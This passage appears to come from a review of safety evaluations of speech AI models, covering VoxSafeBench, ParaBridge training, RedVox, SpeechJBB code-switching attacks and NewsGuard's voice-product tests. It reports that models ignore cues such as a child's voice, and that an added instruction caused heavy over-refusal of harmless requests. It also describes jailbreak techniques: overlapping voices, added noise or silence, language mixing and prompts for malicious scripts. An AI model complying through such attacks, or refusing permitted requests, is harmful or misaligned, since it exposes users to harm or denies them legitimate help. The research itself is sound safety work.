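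They then wrote the cue into the request, for example by adding "The speaker is a child", and gave it to three text models. The safest of the three serves as a reference. Two of the speech models also answered with the cue written out. If $A$ is a model's score when the cue is in the audio, $T$ its score when the cue is in writing, and $R$ the reference, its shortfall has two parts:

$$R - A = (T - A) + (R - T)$$

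The first part disappears when the cue is put into words, while the second remains even then. These are the safety awareness rates, in percent:

| Cue | Gemini 3 Pro, audio | Gemini 3 Pro, written | Qwen3-Omni thinking, audio | Qwen3-Omni thinking, written | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 39.5 | 85.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 | 92.5 |
| Slurred speech | 76.1 | 92.0 | 25.9 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
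| Child in background | 42.5 | 75.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 | 99.5 |
| Symbolic background, such as an anthem | 50.9 | 85.0 | 13.8 | 48.5 | 100.0 |
| Angry voice | 16.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 | 88.8 |

Models sometimes miss the cue in the audio. MiMo-Audio recognised a child's voice only 1.0% of the time, so we can't expect it to take one into account. Every model struggles to recognise dangerous surroundings. In a yes-or-no test of whether an action was safe given the background sound, seven models were right on 90.8% of harmless recordings but only 46.9% of dangerous ones, so they leaned towards calling actions safe.

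A model can recognise a child's voice without adjusting its answer. Qwen3-Omni recognised 90.0% of the children's voices when asked, but took only 0.5% of them into account in its answers. Gemini 3 Pro falls 53 points short of the reference on children's voices, and stating in text that the speaker is a child recovers 45.5 of those points. Since it also recognises most of the voices, its main problem is failing to use the cue in its answers.

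Models can choose the wrong response even when they have the relevant information about the speaker. When told that the speaker was angry, Gemini 3 Pro gave the response the benchmark counts as correct only 32.0% of the time. That response is to acknowledge the anger and calm the speaker down before, for example, explaining how to handle a sharpened knife. This expectation is more debatable than expecting a model to withhold drill instructions from a child, since some people would find the response patronizing.

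Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem for frontier models is failing to act on cues they have detected. The evidence is good for Gemini 3 Pro but weaker for the thinking version of Qwen3-Omni. For four of the five cues in the table, putting the cue in writing removes less than half of Qwen3-Omni's shortfall. The shortfall is measured against a demanding reference, the safest of three models, but the result still suggests that Qwen3-Omni often hasn't learned the expected response.

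The recognition test uses the same recordings as the safety test, so a model that called every voice a child's would get a perfect score on children's voices. A separate test with three age groups gives better evidence that the models can recognize age from a voice. Gemini 3 Pro was right 76.0% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 59.0%, while guessing would give about 33%.

Most of the second tier uses synthetic speech, so Wang and colleagues had three adults record some of the scripts and reran seven models. Average safety awareness was 8.5% with angry human speech and 5.5% with angry synthetic speech, and the difference between human and synthetic speech was at most 3.2 points for any safety cue they tried. But they didn't record real children or people slurring their words. Listeners identified the synthetic children's voices more than 95% of the time, which shows that the cue is audible but not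 that the voices are realistic.

The benchmark also includes recordings in which a second voice makes a harmful request underneath a harmless one. Wang and colleagues describe this as a jailbreak unique to speech and report that it caused 81.6% of Kimi-Audio's unsafe responses. But the model gave only 38 unsafe responses to 552 recordings, so the overlap caused unsafe responses to 31 recordings, or about 6% of them.

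### Privacy and fairness

Privacy is an exception to the good first-tier results. When a request involved details such as passwords or card numbers, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of typed cases and 77.7% of clean spoken ones. Yet it performed best of the models when other people could overhear a sensitive conversation, warning the user or holding back 94.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o-Audio.

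In the fairness tests, models often picked one of two people who said the same thing but differed in voice, accent or background. Seven models stayed neutral only 2.8% of the time on average. The low rate was partly due to the question format, because adding an explicit neutral option raised it to 14.3%.

### Training models to use what they hear

If a model recognises a child's voice but ignores it, reminding it to pay attention may help. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, June 2026), by a team that overlaps with VoxSafeBench's, found that such a reminder raised the average VoxSafeBench score of Qwen3-Omni's thinking version from 14.6% to 29.0%. But reminders compete with a developer's other instructions and can lose influence in long conversations, so *ParaBridge* trains the model to behave as if it had the reminder.

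The same model acts as both student and teacher. First, it hears a recording without the reminder and writes an answer. Then, at each position $t$ in that answer, software calculates two sets of next-word probabilities, $p_t$ without the reminder and $q_t$ with it. Training brings the first closer to the second by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the answer:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,m_t), \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t + q_t)$$

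Suppose a child asks about the power drill, and the answer can start with only one of two words. Without the reminder, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Since" (as in "Since you sound quite young") 0.1. With the reminder, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and the divergence is about 0.148. If training moves the probabilities without the reminder to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to about 0.020. The teacher's probabilities are the training target, so nobody has to write example answers.

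The researchers trained on 1,000 recordings that had either a child speaking or a child in the background. They froze the audio encoder and adapted the backbone with LoRA. These are the safety awareness rates, in percent:

| Cue | Original model | Original, with reminder | After training, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in background | 0.0 | 45.8 | 58.6 |
| Child's voice | 6.1 | 17.1 | 18.4 |
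| Emotion | 0.0 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| Slurred speech | 8.0 | 13.2 | 14.9 |
| Symbolic background | 18.3 | 13.0 | 21.5 |

ParaBridge's headline average rose from 14.6% to 40.3%. This includes accuracy on the yes-or-no test of dangerous surroundings, which rose from 55.5% to 73.0%. Without that test, the average for the five cues in the table rose from 6.5% to 33.8%. This is a large gain, but it comes mainly from two cues, and the trained model still failed to take a child's voice into account more than 80% of the time.

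The gain on emotion is impressive because the training recordings didn't target emotion, but it is uncertain. VoxSafeBench's percentages imply only 80 recordings for this cue, and ParaBridge's emotion scores can't all come from the same number of responses. ParaBridge also reports a starting score of 29.4% with the reminder, far above the 1.3% VoxSafeBench reports for the same model.

A model could score well by treating every question as risky, so the researchers made harmless versions with an adult's voice, no child in the background or a neutral tone. The trained model gave an unnecessary warning or refusal in 3.4% of these cases on average, compared with 6.1% for the original model with the reminder. This is good evidence that it responds to the cue and not just the words.

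Training hardly changed the model's recognition of vocal cues, which fits the idea that it learned to use information it already had. Its scores on general tests of audio understanding, spoken assistance and written science questions changed by less than 0.4 points. MiMo-Audio's thinking version gained much less from the same method. For example, its safety awareness with a child's voice rose only from 1.8% to 3.1%. VoxSafeBench found that this version rarely recognised a child's voice, so the reminder probably gave it little to learn from.

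The VoiceBench tasks in these general tests don't include AdvBench. Roh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless audio can weaken refusals, so someone should check whether the trained model still refuses plainly harmful requests.

The biggest weakness appeared in longer conversations. When two harmless exchanges came before the risky question, with the same voices and background throughout, safety awareness was 7.2% with a child in the background and 8.6% with a child's voice. The original model with the reminder scored even lower, at 1.1% and 7.1%. Children usually ask more than one question, so a model with such low safety awareness by the third isn't ready to protect them.

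## RedVox: real voices, five languages and deployed models

Most of the tests so far used synthetic voices, and most were only in English. RedVox, a benchmark from June 2026, uses recordings of volunteers speaking English, French, German, Italian or Spanish. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used it to test eight models. Unsafe answers were about twice as common in the other four languages as in English. The safest model scored well partly because it misunderstood what it was asked.

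### Recording harmful requests

The volunteers, 52 researchers from seven European institutions, worked from two written datasets. SHADES supplied 181 stereotypes about groups such as women or the rich, and M-ALERT supplied 350 requests about crime, drugs, weapons, sexual content and self-harm. The English speakers covered all of these, and speakers of the other languages covered about half. The requests are plain ones that an ordinary user might make, with no attempt to get past a model's safeguards.

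Only half of the volunteers agreed to let the team publish their recordings, so the released set has 26 voices and 3,414 of the original 6,118 entries. Each request appears in four entries, which leaves about 850 requests across the five languages. The Spanish part has three voices and about 90 requests. The models rank almost exactly the same on the released set as on the full one, but the smaller set gives less certain results for individual languages.

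Answers to a questionnaire help explain why so many researchers use synthetic speech for this work. Of the volunteers who replied, 61.5% said they were uncomfortable with releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things, and 56.4% felt more responsible for harmful words they spoke than for those they typed.

### Two formats, neither of them speech alone

In the first format, a volunteer speaks the harmful part and a short typed question follows. For our forbidden coin question, the volunteer might say "I want to know how the vanishing coin trick works", and the typed line would be "Can you explain it?" In the second format, the whole request is typed and comes with six seconds of silence, background noise or a babble of voices. Savoldi and colleagues also ran these typed requests with no recording.

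The typed requests use the same words with and without a recording, so any difference in results comes from the added sound. The spoken format is less directly comparable to typed text because it also splits the request in two and may change its wording.

RedVox has no version in which the user only speaks. Savoldi and colleagues left it out because the volunteers' time was limited and models understand purely spoken instructions less well. *Do What I Say* (2026) found that models score considerably better with typed instructions than with spoken ones on tasks with written output. The choice is reasonable, but it means RedVox may overstate the risk from someone who only talks to a model. In the Monash team's study, a typed instruction more than doubled Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate on spoken questions.

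### Results by model and language

A model judge, GPT-5.5, labelled the answers. It called an answer controversial if its harmfulness depended on the context, or if the model asked a clarifying question without giving any substance. Answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request counted as safe by accident. These are the results in percent, which the paper appears to round down:

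| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, lowest and highest of the other four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 5 |
| Gemma 4 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 6 to 8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 12 to 19 |
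| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 15 to 26 |
| Voxtral | 21 | 18 | 0 | 14 | 24 to 28 |

None of the three proprietary models (the first three rows) gave more than 3.1% unsafe answers. Qwen3-Omni, which anyone can download, came close at 3.4%. Savoldi and colleagues' breakdown puts Voxtral's rate at 21%, although they describe it as roughly one in four, a rate it reaches only outside English.

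If controversial answers count as failures, the ranking changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro does worse than Qwen3-Omni, with about 16% against 10%. Controversial answers were most common for stereotypes. Models often agreed with flattering or harmless-sounding ones, such as the claim that Germans are hard-working and always on time. The judge was also less reliable when it had to separate controversial from unsafe answers. Against 250 answers labelled by people, its F1 score was 0.79 with three labels and 0.89 with those two merged.

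Across all models, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. The direction is convincing because all eight models were less safe outside English, except Gemini 3.1 Pro in Spanish. JALMBench found a similar rise for several models that did well in English. The size of the gap is harder to determine because the released recordings no longer contain the same requests in every language. For example, stereotypes make up 37% of the Spanish entries but 21% of the French ones.

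### Results by input format

Models gave unsafe or controversial answers most often when requests were spoken, at rates between 10% and 44% depending on the model. For most of the open models, the rate was lowest for typed requests, higher for typed requests with a recording, and highest when the harmful part was spoken.

The first of these steps is more informative. Adding silence or noise to a typed request raised Voxtral's share by up to 20 percentage points, even though the recording contained no request. Qwen3-Omni was the exception among the open models, as its share rose with only one kind of sound. The Monash team had already seen noise and silence weaken refusals in models from 2023 and 2024, so the problem has persisted in newer models.

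Phi-4-Multimodal gave harmful or controversial answers 44% of the time in RedVox, compared with harmful answers 3.25% of the time in Microsoft's own spoken test. Part of the gap comes from counting controversial answers and including stereotypes among the requests. But Microsoft's figure clearly doesn't describe how the model responds to every kind of plain request.

Savoldi and colleagues also used the full set of recordings to compare native and non-native speakers of English. Most models responded to the two groups in almost the same way. GPT-realtime-2 showed the largest difference, mainly because it gave non-native speakers more answers that were harmless but irrelevant.

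### Safe by accident

The idea comes from research on models that take images. In *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) separated answers in which the model recognises that a request is unsafe, which they called safe by design, from answers that are harmless only because the model missed the danger. Accidentally safe answers are weaker evidence of safety, because a slightly more capable model might understand the same request and comply.

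A low rate of unsafe answers can be misleading. One of the models, xGen-MM, answered 14.0% of the requests unsafely, but another 54.0% of its answers were safe only by accident. Excluding those accidentally safe answers, about 30% were unsafe.

When a model asks what the user means, Röttger and colleagues count it as safe by accident but RedVox counts it as controversial, so we can't compare the two studies' rates directly.

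In RedVox, 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's answers were safe only by accident, because the model had misunderstood the request. This was far more than for any other model, and in German the figure was 16%. GPT-realtime-2 probably still ranks first for safety among the eight models, since no more than about 2% of its answers to requests it understood were unsafe. If it had answered every misunderstood request unsafely, its unsafe rate would have been 11% or 12%, slightly worse than Qwen2-Audio's, but there is no reason to expect a rate that high.

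### Scoring only what the model understood

In their March 2026 study, Aloufi and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding requests that the tested model misunderstood, according to a judge model. The judge labels the remaining answers as refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with a warning or harmful answers. The last two count as successful attacks.

Aloufi and colleagues publish only the rates for understood requests, but we can work backwards to the rates for all requests. They tested 100 requests in each of 14 categories, so a refusal rate of 30.93% on animal abuse must mean that Phi-4-Multimodal refused 30 of the 97 requests it understood. Doing this for every category gives:

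| | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood, of 1,400 | 1,340 | 1,269 |
| Refusals | 678 | 588 |
| Risky or harmful answers | 134 | 146 |
| Refusal rate, all requests | 48.4% | 42.0% |
| Refusal rate, understood requests | 50.6% | 46.3% |
| Attack success rate, all requests | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| Attack success rate, understood requests | 10.0% | 11.5% |

Phi-4-Multimodal's refusal rate is 6.4 points higher than Qwen2-Audio's when all requests are counted, and 4.3 points higher when only understood requests are. About a third of the difference therefore came from Qwen2-Audio's poorer understanding rather than a weaker tendency to refuse. Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate also rises when misunderstood requests are excluded, so including them hid some of its harmfulness. These corrections are small because both models understood more than 90% of the requests, but they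 would change the conclusion for a model like xGen-MM.

This kind of scoring has two weaknesses. The judge counts a relevant refusal as a sign of understanding, so a model that replies "I can't help with that" to speech it couldn't make out may still pass. The two models also understood different requests, and Qwen2-Audio may have missed mainly the harder ones. Comparing them only on requests that both understood would be fairer.

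In a sample of 50 answers, the judge and a human annotator agreed on 96% of the decisions about understanding but only 68% of the safety labels. The safety labels are therefore less reliable than the overall agreement of 85% suggests.

### Mixing two languages in one request

People who speak several languages often switch between them mid-sentence (code-switching), as in "Comment fonctionne the vanishing coin trick?" Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, tested whether code-switching weakens refusals. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless English requests from JailbreakBench, translated them into the other four RedVox languages, and made mixed versions for all ten pairs of languages. One synthetic voice read everything aloud, and native or near-native speakers checked the results.

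The table gives averages for nine models on the harmful requests, in percent. A model judge sorted the answers into refusals, off-topic answers and harmful ones. The last column applies the idea from the previous section by leaving out the off-topic answers:

| Recording | Refused | Off-topic | Harmful | Harmful, without off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54 | 2.00 | 16.39 | 16.7 |
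| English and another language | 79.32 | 3.67 | 17.01 | 17.7 |
| Two languages other than English | 69.76 | 9.28 | 20.92 | 23.1 |

Mixing English with another language made little difference. With two other languages, the refusal rate fell by about 12 percentage points, but more than half of the lost refusals were replaced by off-topic answers. The pattern held for eight of the nine models.

The exception was SALMONN, whose share of harmful answers fell from 24.8% to 10.7%. It refused 62% of the harmless requests even when they were in one language, and it could barely transcribe speech in any of the five languages. Ceccatelli and colleagues also counted empty answers as refusals. The drop in harmful answers is therefore more likely to have happened because SALMONN couldn't understand the requests than because it recognized them as harmful.

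The comparison exaggerates the effect of mixing because the single-language average includes English, where the models usually did best, and the last row doesn't. If no harmful request in English had succeeded, the other four languages would have averaged 20.5% harmful answers, almost as many as the mixtures. So mixing may have added anywhere from 0.4 to 4.5 points. The evidence that mixing reduces refusals is stronger, because even if the models had refused every English request, mixing would still account for a drop of about 7 points.

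The models understood requests that mixed languages less well. They carried out 70.9% of the harmless requests in one language but only 55.7% of those that mixed two languages other than English, and their off-topic answers rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poor comprehension can't explain why harmful answers became more common, because a model that misunderstands a request can't give a relevant harmful answer to it.

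That argument covers a model that understood nothing, but not one that caught the subject and missed the word that made the request harmful. Such a model might well give a helpful answer. The judge was also least reliable on mixtures of this kind, agreeing with people 77% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an answer was harmful or merely off-topic. Of the answers the judge called harmful over the whole sample, people considered 19% off-topic. Errors of that sort could account for a rise of 4.5 points or less.

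Voxtral is the clearest case of a model that understands and complies. It carried out 68.5% of the harmless requests in two languages other than English and gave harmful answers to 49.8% of the harmful ones. But it also gave harmful answers to 46.8% of requests in a single language, so mixing languages isn't its main problem.

Ceccatelli and colleagues tried instructing the models in writing to restate each request in English and check its intent before answering. GPT-4o's harmful answers fell only from 11.1% to 9.7%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 89.3%. The obvious alternative for developers to try is safety training on speech in several languages.

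### What developers report

Few developers publish tests that would reveal these gaps. Savoldi and colleagues searched the technical reports and model cards of 38 speech models for terms such as "safety", "toxicity" and "jailbreak". For just 11 of the models, developers documented a safety evaluation and named the languages it covered. For three more, including Gemini 3, they discussed safety testing without naming the languages.

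Only three of the 38 (8%) reported results in a language other than English. SeaLLMs-Audio covers English and three Southeast Asian languages, Raon Speech covers English and Korean, and Phi-4-Multimodal covers eight languages. Phi-4-Multimodal has the broadest documentation of the three but the second-worst result in RedVox, so thorough reporting doesn't guarantee safety. Some developers may also have run tests that they didn't publish.

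The survey also found that only seven of the models had any documentation of safety training, data filtering or other safeguards. Users of the other models cannot tell whether refusals come from deliberate safety work on speech or are inherited from the text backbone.

### Voice products and false news

RedVox tests models directly, but most people use them through products with extra safeguards. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested three such products for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They also looked at a different harm, testing whether ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ would repeat false claims in realistic audio that someone could share on social media.

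They chose 20 false claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation, and put each to the products in three ways. A neutral prompt asked whether the claim was true, a leading one assumed that it was, and a malicious one asked for a script presenting it as fact, often in the style of a radio report. These are the numbers of prompts, out of 20 of each kind, that produced a false claim:

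| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Malicious | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Total, of 60 | 13 | 14 | 0 |

The opening of NewsGuard's report swaps the malicious-prompt rates for ChatGPT and Gemini. The counts here follow the body of the report and its chart, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. The rates are too close to rank the two products.

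The subject of the prompt affected the failure rate more than the choice between ChatGPT and Gemini did. Gemini Live repeated foreign disinformation in response to 6 of 15 prompts and ChatGPT Voice in response to 5, but on health Gemini Live failed once and ChatGPT Voice never did. False health claims, such as those about vaccines, are old and well known, while some of the political claims concerned events only weeks old, and the models may have had no information about them. If so, many of these failures come from missing knowledge, and training a model to refuse more often would be a poor way to fix them.

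Amazon credits Alexa+'s result to its safeguards and to agreements with news organisations such as the Associated Press and Reuters. Access to current news may well help, but Blachez and colleagues couldn't check this from outside Amazon. Zero failures in 60 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The test also included no requests for radio scripts about true events, so Alexa+ might have declined those as well.
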